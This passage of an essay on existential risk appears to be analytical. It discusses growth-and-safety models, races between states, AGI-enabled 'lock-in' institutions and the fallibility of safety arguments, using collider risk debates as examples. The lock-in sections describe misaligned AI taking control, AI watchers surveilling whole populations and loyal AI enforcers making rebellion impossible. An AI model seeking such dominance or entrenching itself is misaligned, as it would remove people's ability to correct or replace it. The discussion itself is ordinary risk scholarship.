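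Jones's 2024 paper on AI has a similar structure. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article that favours faster progress, the paper finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives. In Jones's models humanity becomes safe once it stops, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model requires growth to reach safety. A world that stopped now might not be perfectly safe, however, because it would still have nuclear arsenals.

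Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their model to transition risk by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Without a safety policy, speed doesn't change the total risk when ζ is 1, because society runs the same dangerous experiments sooner. Faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. Once a planner is spending on safety, this threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ.

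The line moves so far partly because, in this model, a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they have not studied transition risk thoroughly. With steady growth, long-run survival remains possible if β is greater than α + ζ. But if all the danger comes from new developments, stopping completely is safest.

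In the newer version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, according to a passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. There may then be a safest speed, beyond which going faster makes survival less likely, but that speed is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

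### Whether spending can keep ahead of danger

Thorstad's objections in *High risk, low reward* concern an earlier model, which Aschenbrenner published as a draft in 2020. In that model, society divides its workers between consumption goods, which raise the hazard, and safety goods, which lower it. Thorstad therefore objects that the model treats consumption as the source of dangers that come mainly from technology, although consumption does drive climate change.

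The 2024 model meets this objection as he states it, because in it technology now raises the hazard directly. But it still treats giving up consumption as a remedy for every danger. That makes sense for an industrial process that a government can ban, but is less convincing for a published recipe for a pathogen, which a few people could use however much everyone else gave up.

Thorstad also objects that safety technology can be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it. The newer model has a single measure of technology, so its hazard function already includes any such side effects. But this doesn't answer the objection, because requiring β to be greater than α amounts to assuming that the side effects never outweigh the benefits of safety spending.

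Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the requirement by pointing out that, without it, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth doesn't affect survival. That is a good reason to set the other case aside when advising on growth, but it isn't evidence that spending can keep ahead of the risk. In an appendix example where α and β are equal and the hazard is proportional to consumption, the chance of long-run survival is zero, even with optimal policy and exponential growth. Aschenbrenner had also warned in his 2020 abstract that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and research had rapidly diminishing returns.

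The evidence on β is encouraging but covers only the early stages of spending on safety. Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that well-targeted spending of $400 billion over a decade would lower that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would cut the risk by about 5% at a cost of 0.064% of world consumption, which implies a β of at least 87 at present levels of spending, whereas the simulation uses 2. But the chance of long-run survival depends on how much further sacrifices reduce risk after society has already given up nearly all its potential consumption, and nobody has evidence about that.

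The model also requires enormous growth. If technology in the simulated world grew at 2% a year for another 500 years and then stopped, it would be about 22,000 times as productive as today, and people would be giving up more than 99% of what they could consume, yet the hazard would still be about 2% per century. To reduce the hazard to 7 in 100 million per century, which allows an even chance of lasting a billion years, growth would have to continue for about 3,600 years and multiply technology by more than 10^31. Thorstad objects to models of exponentially growing value on the grounds that such growth cannot go on forever, and the same objection applies here.

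More effective safeguards would shorten the wait. In another appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine that people add layers of protection to each unit of production, and that each layer stops the same fraction of the failures that get past the others. With the simulation's growth rate and curvature, the hazard would eventually fall by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and the same reduction would take roughly 1,500 years. This result requires the layers to fail independently.

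All these versions assume that society could eliminate man-made risk by giving up all its consumption. If even one serious danger remained however much society gave up, no amount of wealth could reduce the hazard below the level of that danger.

### One planner or many

Thorstad's remaining objection, which the newer model doesn't resolve, is that real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Because safety is a global public good, a country that pays for it bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the spending to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusions about growth could fail if policy were bad enough for long enough. They cite Shulman and Thornley's view that policy is far from optimal even by the standards of ordinary government cost-benefit analysis. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and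 a co-author similarly conclude that even a low probability of AI catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety, and that present efforts are insufficient.

To measure the effect of free-riding in the model, suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each of which cares only about its own people. Each country then counts only one-twentieth of the benefit of its safety measures, and the balance becomes C^(1−γ) = βδv/20. At any level of consumption, the countries tolerate a hazard twenty times as high as a single planner would. But the hazard still falls at the same rate in the long run, so indefinite survival remains possible.

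However, if the simulation's other settings stay the same, the turning point comes more than a century later, the hazard peaks at about 1.6% a year, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today falls from 65% to roughly 2%. Thorstad thought a twentyfold gain from unity was far too small for the pessimist, but in this model it accounts for most of the difference between probable survival and almost certain catastrophe.

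Rivalry between states is a greater problem, because it removes the reason to expect risk to fall at all. The planner turns to safety because extra consumption becomes less and less valuable. But a government that builds dangerous weapons because it fears conquest won't necessarily fear it less as it grows richer, especially if its rivals are growing richer too. A commenter made this point in 2019 under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first draft, arguing that fear of being conquered can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are".

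In a recent draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing increases consumption, the competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, though the outcome is often still inefficient. So greater wealth can still lead to more safety under competition when the prize is income. This is much less clear if each side thinks that losing means being conquered. Currie also finds that trust between the competitors improves the outcome, and that a team with a large enough lead may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for everyone and still win.

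## The case that one stabilizing transition is enough

Growing wealth may never make the world safe if rival states keep arming out of fear of each other. An older idea is that humanity could get through a single dangerous period and end the rivalry by setting up an order that can keep the peace and sustain itself. The risk would then stay low. If this works, safety won't depend on people first becoming vastly richer, or on later generations choosing it again every century.

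### One passage to get through

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined many planets whose inhabitants gain the power to destroy themselves. Some limit its use and survive the time of perils, and the rest perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Both looked to space settlement for lasting safety. Thorstad thinks it would come too late and do little against the worst dangers.

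*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop challengers from emerging.

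He also thought it more likely than not that Earth would eventually have one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. That trend is weak evidence that nations will unite under a world government, because every earlier union had outsiders to unite against and a world government would have none.

Ord's version in *The Precipice* doesn't depend on a single government. He divides the task into preserving humanity's potential, by getting through the immediate dangers, and protecting it, by building safeguards that last. People can do this without foreseeing every future risk, as long as they are on a course where they take new dangers seriously and manage or avoid them from the start. If the risk began at 1% a century and fell by a tenth each century, the risks over all future centuries would add up to 10%, and humanity would have about a 90%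 chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks a constant level of effort might achieve this, because a better understanding of risk, or an institution that manages it, also protects later centuries.

But people still have to stay on the course, so Thorstad's worry about careless generations applies to Ord's plan in full.

### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe something that might hold a civilisation to its course in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Forethought, a research organisation, published. Their argument assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they think, people could bring about *lock-in*, an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change for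 a very long time. The argument has three premises:

1. Digital systems can preserve detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people can build institutions out of AI systems that faithfully and competently pursue those values.
3. A *dominant institution*, meaning a body with uncontested military and economic power over the whole civilisation, can prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

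"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. Those goals could be almost anything, including democratic government, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or reverence for one religion.

The first premise rests on storing minds as well as texts. An institution could run a stored AI system, or a digital copy of a human brain, and ask it what it thinks about a new dilemma. The Bible, by contrast, doesn't record enough of its writers' views to show what they would have thought about a modern one. Keeping copies in many places, with digital error correction, would protect the stored mind from accidents.

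For the second premise to hold, the builders would have to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of this. The systems would need no more than human-level ability, and their values would only have to be close to those of their makers. They could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could forbid faster, less trustworthy rivals. The institution could also test the systems and reset them to earlier states to stop their goals from drifting as they learned. If nobody solves the alignment problem in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would probably itself be an existential catastrophe.

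For the third premise to hold, the institution would only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not govern. Even constant surveillance of everyone might become affordable. The three estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about 7% of output.

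### Why earlier orders fell

No government has lasted even a few thousand years unchanged, so the claim that an institution could last millions needs some explanation. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that each of the main causes of past instability could disappear.

A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth, and outsiders have ended many regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without attacking it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the sight of richer and happier countries made Soviet party members lose faith in communism.

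Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing. But ending ageing may add little stability. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing. Most of the added stability would therefore have to come from removing other causes of change.

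New technology has changed values as well as power. Farming gathered people into large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such upheavals would end if people ran out of major technologies to invent. They might stop mattering sooner, because a coalition that already had overwhelming power and unlimited loyal workers could probably overcome any advantage a new invention gave its opponents.

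Rebellions usually succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems replaced those soldiers and police, rebels would have to defeat the regime outright while far outnumbered. This seems the most convincing of the four explanations, because such systems would end every ruler's dependence on people who might change sides. It also seems the most alarming, because that dependence has limited what tyrants can do.

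### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third premises solid and the second less certain. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of perfectly stable AI values, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

They are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. To last a trillion years, it would also have to travel to other stars and survive whatever physical events might occur in that time. Those events are hard to predict, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least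 20%.

These figures concern whether such a society is feasible, assuming that AGI exists. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build one, let alone a good one.

The claim they hold most firmly would not be enough for a very long future, either. Suppose an institution has a 90% chance of lasting a million years. If the risk is constant, its chance of failing is about 1 in 100,000 per century, thousands of times lower than any published estimate of the risk the world faces today. But if that risk never fell, the institution would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years.

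The three worry most about aliens as an exception, because another civilisation might be stronger than ours when we met it. The best models they know of suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave each small cluster of galaxies permanently out of reach of the others, and an institution that controlled its own cluster would then be safe from outsiders. The other limits are that usable energy will eventually run out and that something could disrupt the whole universe, though standard cosmology predicts no such disruption.

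### Doubts about whether anything would stay fixed

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) reviewed a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that makes a similar case. Hanson denies that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die of old age either, but it keeps changing and becomes harder to use and repair.

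His examples show that immortality is not enough, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it alone. Firms change partly because new people replace the founders, whereas an institution could keep consulting an exact copy of its founding system. Software often stops working because the systems around it change, and a sufficiently powerful institution could slow or stop that change. But an institution that avoids change in this way may also fail to learn what it needs to survive.

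Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everybody else, which he finds unlikely. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't require a takeover, because the major powers could create the institution by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues regard getting them to agree as a bigger obstacle than the cost. They suggest that AI could help with this too, since rivals who don't trust each other could jointly design systems to represent a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it.

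In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how two countries could build all their military and law-enforcement AI to obey a treaty between them, so that neither could later decide to break it. This would address an arms race that continues only because the countries don't trust each other. However, each side would have to verify what the other's systems were built to do, and MacAskill claims only that this would be possible in principle, given better methods of examining how AI systems work internally.

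Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later calls this one of the weakest parts of his case. He expects technology to end ageing and natural disasters and to let governments see what their people are doing. He is much less sure that it would end competition between societies, because a government in full control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

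Karnofsky gives some reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave each other alone. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Even if competition continues, he thinks it could make the future predictable by filling the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings. Another possibility is a world that people deliberately keep open and changeable. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

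If defence is easy enough, stability doesn't require a dominant institution. MacAskill argues that whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely, and that settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology. By his estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to launch small probes at close to the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If he is right, Thorstad's estimate of many millennia before humanity spreads over many light years is much too long. Such settlements would also offer some protection against shared disasters, but each could still ruin itself, and its neighbours might be unable to intervene.

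MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as its expected variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That is consistent with either a one-in-three chance that everything important is settled by 2100 or a gradual narrowing that leaves most questions open. The estimate therefore gives little support to the idea that one decisive transition is close, and it covers bad outcomes as well as good ones.

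### Building stability in stages

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could work towards lasting a million years in stages. It might first do enough to remain stable for a few decades, then use those decades to secure a few centuries, and so on. Its founders could spread the effort over time, develop better technology as they went, and put off deciding which values to make permanent. They might start for selfish reasons, because AI could compress so much political and technological change into a single year that rulers would need new safeguards just to live out their natural lives. Once those safeguards were in place, further stability might take few additional resources.

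MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for the point at which each period of security is long enough to secure a longer one. In his example, a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure 40 more.

If the stages keep doubling in length and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, a civilisation has a 76% chance (0.99^27) of surviving the 27 stages it takes to pass a billion years. The risk per century falls as the stages get longer, to only about 1 in 10 million during a stage of ten million years. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% per stage, only about 6% of such civilisations would last a billion years.

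For an unlimited future, the risks of all the stages must have a finite sum, so longer stages alone are not enough. A constant 1% risk per stage has an infinite sum, however long the stages become. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at every stage, the total is 2% and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. So each stage has to make the next one both longer and less likely to fail. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect longer stages, and the growing experience they describe might also make the stages safer, but they don't show that this improvement would continue without end.

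They also give a reason to expect that societies will stabilise sooner or later. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and stable states last, it will enter one given enough time. Karnofsky makes the same point about governments, arguing that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in because it may never get another choice after choosing it once.

This leaves out the possibility that catastrophe comes first. If a society has a chance s of stabilising in each century and a chance r of catastrophe, and the two never happen together, the chance that it stabilises first is

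s/(s + r).

If the chance of stabilising is 5% per century, the chance of stabilising before an existential catastrophe is 83% when the risk of catastrophe is 1% per century, but only 20% when that risk is 20%. Hoping that stability will arrive by itself is therefore reasonable only for someone who thinks the present risk is already fairly low.

### A stable order can be a bad one

The argument so far doesn't show that the lasting order would be a good one. Human extinction counts as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, and it is hard to think of a more stable outcome. A permanent tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed humanity's prospects as completely. The catastrophe would then have happened during the transition, and the centuries of stability that followed would not be evidence of safety.

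Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), sees danger in the same conditions that make lock-in feasible. Totalitarian states have struggled because leaders must hand over power, and because contact with freer countries demoralises their potential successors. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A regime that could design its subjects might not need to watch them, because it could give them preferences that made rebellion unthinkable.

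Human survival is a separate matter from the institution's survival. Finnveden and colleagues expect their institution to withstand an asteroid or a supervolcano because its machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust blocked the sunlight. They dismiss natural pandemics mainly because germs don't infect machines and an AI civilisation would not have to rely on humans. That is a good argument that the institution would survive, but it could meet all their conditions after the last human had died. Whether it protected people would depend on its goals.

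A lasting order may also stop adapting. Finnveden and colleagues' most confident claim relies on the option of complete stagnation, and some of their remedies for drift involve avoiding new ideas. But Ord's kind of security requires people to notice new dangers and deal with them as they arise. A stagnant society would create fewer new dangers, but it would still face any it had already created. Finnveden and colleagues concede that stopping too early could leave a civilisation unable to escape the end of life on Earth. They suggest that an institution might instead resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This would keep some ability to correct mistakes, provided nobody captured those sources.

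Bostrom had warned that a singleton makes a whole civilisation depend on one decision-maker. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries can show what went wrong. A singleton's mistakes would have no such remedies from outside. He thought a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Finnveden and colleagues similarly propose several separate interpreters of the institution's goals, so that a fault in one need not spread to the others. Their main doubt about whether the institution could prevent worldwide destruction is cybersecurity, because a hack that a divided world could survive might disable a centralised one.

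In his book, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before humanity settles anything permanently, with institutions strong enough to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson thinks those institutions would be the most likely cause of premature lock-in. This is slightly at odds with his doubts about stable values, but an authority does not have to last forever to do permanent harm.

Even a dangerous transition could be worth making if the alternative is to remain at risk. Suppose the transition has a 30% chance of producing a permanently bad order, and otherwise reduces the risk of existential catastrophe to 1 in 100 million per century. The chance of a good future lasting a billion years is then 63%, whereas a world that stays at 1% risk per century has practically no chance of one. Delaying the transition to prepare for it can improve these odds, depending on the present risk. If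 that risk is 1% per century, a century's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a bad order from 30% to 29%. If the present risk is 20% per century, the delay has to reduce that chance to below 12.5%.

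## The case that every safety argument may itself be wrong

If a stabilising transition lowered the risk to 1 in 100 million per century, humanity would have a good chance of lasting a billion years. But nobody can observe a risk that small directly, so the figure would have to rest on an argument, which might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake is often far larger than the tiny probability an argument yields.

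### What a tiny probability leaves out

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. An expert who calculates the probability of X is really giving P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to about a thousand times the stated risk. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

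A mistake in the argument could also have made the danger look larger than it is. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Allowing for mistakes can therefore raise that estimate a lot, though it would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three, and write the chance that it is sound as

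P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

T means that the background theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model built from it is good enough, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, had the right theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

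To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in science and medicine. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, but a 2007 study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time.

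These rates are a rough guide at best. Most of the errors in the journals were rounding or transcription mistakes, which seldom overturn a conclusion, and physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

### The argument for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply their method to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on in 2008. Critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson, a legal scholar and critic of CERN's handling of the matter, recounts how the case for the collider's safety changed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

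In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN study group replied that any such black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which most physicists expect but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned whether the radiation occurs, and CERN commissioned new work.

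*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) presented the result, drawing on a longer paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Ellis and colleagues still give Hawking radiation as a reason for confidence, although Johnson writes that CERN had by then stopped relying on it. But they argue that the LHC would be safe even without Hawking radiation.

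The argument that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is safe starts from cosmic rays. Over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth without destroying it, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

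To deal with this difference, Ellis and colleagues consider charged and neutral black holes separately. Electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth however fast they started, so cosmic rays would already have left billions of them there. Neutral ones might escape from the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, a black hole inside the Earth would need billions of years to do any harm. If space-time has five or six, black holes would have destroyed those dense stars long before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe.

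Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, estimated a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that one such white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure is valid only if the underlying model of how the black holes form and grow is correct, so it can't support a claim that the risk of disaster is anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰.

### How often such arguments have gone wrong

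Earlier disputes about colliders are better evidence about P(not A) than drug charts are. Before the LHC, critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued mainly from theory that it would not. They added that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, though they admitted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets would make that evidence irrelevant.

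A second group used the rate of exploding stars to put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life, and said it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the group had misread its own result, because the same bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during so long a run. Jaffe and colleagues had also written in their first version that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. Kent's own paper misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson queried it.

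Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found another gap. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. They offered a new upper bound of one in a trillion a year on the risk from accelerators. The bound rests partly on the Earth's late formation. They argued that if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours.

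Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this does not follow. If each planet faces a constant rate of disaster once it forms, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive a given time as one that formed early. Kent seems to be right about black holes and strangelets. His objection is weaker for a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which could also have prevented later planets from forming. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's formation date mainly for that case. Kent also showed that more cautious assumptions would weaken their bound a hundredfold.

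So flaws in this field have been far more common than one in a thousand, even among able people who knew what was at stake. But the colliders may well have been safe all along, and we can't tell from a handful of harmless mistakes whether the chance of disaster when a safety argument is flawed is one in ten or one in a million.

### The danger if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues asked what it would take for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster occurred would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They doubted that the chance of a serious flaw was much below one in a thousand, but granted one in 10,000 for the sake of argument. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought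 it too bold to assume that without a substantive argument.

They admit that nobody has much idea what this second number is. The one in a thousand from their worked example would pass the test. A mistake in an argument for safety does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues say of strangelets that the assumptions needed to undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make a disaster at RHIC any more likely. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes would have to be stable, neutral and quick to grow. The need for all these conditions is a reason to put the danger well below 0.15%, though this argument could be wrong too.

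Ronald Bailey's Reason magazine article *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008) reports that Mangano objected at the Oxford conference that he could apply Ord's figure of one in a thousand "to everything". Ord answered that it applies only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The written paper gives a better answer, which is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so dropping it seems no more likely to be fatal than not dropping it, and the risks cancel. According to a correction to the article, Ord's own estimate for the LHC was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million.

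### Claims about very long periods

A possible flaw matters more to a claim about millennia than to a claim about one century. Suppose the risks in the worked example are per century. If the argument is sound, the risk is one in a billion per century. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand per century for as long as humanity lasts.

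| Period | Cumulative risk if sound | Cumulative risk if flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 | > 99.99% | 1 in 990 |
| 1 billion years | 1% | ≈ 100% | 1.1% |

A credible estimate of the risk can't be far below the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Over longer periods, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw approaches one, so this minimum rises toward the chance of a flaw. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, no one can credibly claim a risk much below one in a thousand over a million years, even if the calculation gives a lower figure.

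This still leaves a 99.9% chance of surviving those million years, so it is less of an obstacle to a long future than it sounds. A single argument is either flawed from the start or sound throughout, so it would be wrong to apply the first century's one-in-a-million risk afresh to every later century. Averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates of risk gives a very different answer from compounding the average rate.

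The outlook is worse if safety depends on a long series of arguments, each with its own chance of being wrong. For example, the LHC's safety case does not cover more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, 2016) redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy, and included astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier studies had not considered.

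Suppose a civilisation approves one new technology a year, each on an argument as good as the one in the worked example. The risk is then about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the chance of lasting a million years is about 37%. Dangers nobody had thought of would add to this risk.

### Arguments that share assumptions

A second argument can reduce the chance of being wrong. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. But if both rely on an assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, they fail together at least one time in 10,000, and adding ten more arguments that rely on the same assumption would not lower that minimum. Testing can help, but only with failures frequent enough for people to have time to observe them.

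Kent noticed this problem in the strangelet debate. Some physicists thought that theory and the evidence from the Moon were reassuring together, even if neither was enough alone. But inferring anything from the Moon requires theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both. The overlap is only partial. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), describes several ways the evidence could fail without affecting the theoretical arguments.

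Dependence between arguments can also favour safety. Ellis and colleagues point out that a black hole could become neutral only by shedding its charge, and that the standard way of doing this relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If the first argument failed because Hawking radiation did not happen, black holes would probably stay charged, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. The argument from the Earth's survival would then be stronger.

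People can share assumptions too. Johnson complains that all five people who wrote the 2008 review came from CERN's Theory Division. Four of them did, but the title page lists the fifth at an institute in Moscow. Independent experts were scarce, since by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other in turn.

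### The risk that exists and the risk that can be claimed

One reply is that this limits what people can claim but doesn't affect how safe the world is. If stable black holes are impossible, the LHC's risk of making one was zero in 2008, regardless of what Ord thought. Kent similarly distinguishes a bound on a risk from an estimate of it. The evidence from the Moon and the stars bounds the risk, but is consistent with a true risk of exactly zero. Likewise, humanity could reach existential security without anyone being able to show that it had.

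The reply is correct about a single experiment but works less well for a civilisation that keeps acting on its safety arguments. If people approve a million technologies, and one in a thousand of the safety arguments is flawed, about a thousand approvals will rest on a mistake. If one in a thousand of the technologies approved on flawed arguments is lethal, we should expect about one catastrophe, so the mistakes themselves add to the danger. A society wrongly convinced of its own safety might also stop maintaining defences it needs.

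Humanity's survival depends on the actual risk, whether or not anyone can prove that it is low. People need a credible claim about the risk when they are about to do something optional and irreversible. Kent would ask whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was as high as the bound allows. The main RHIC bound allows 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion, and he was sure that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people.

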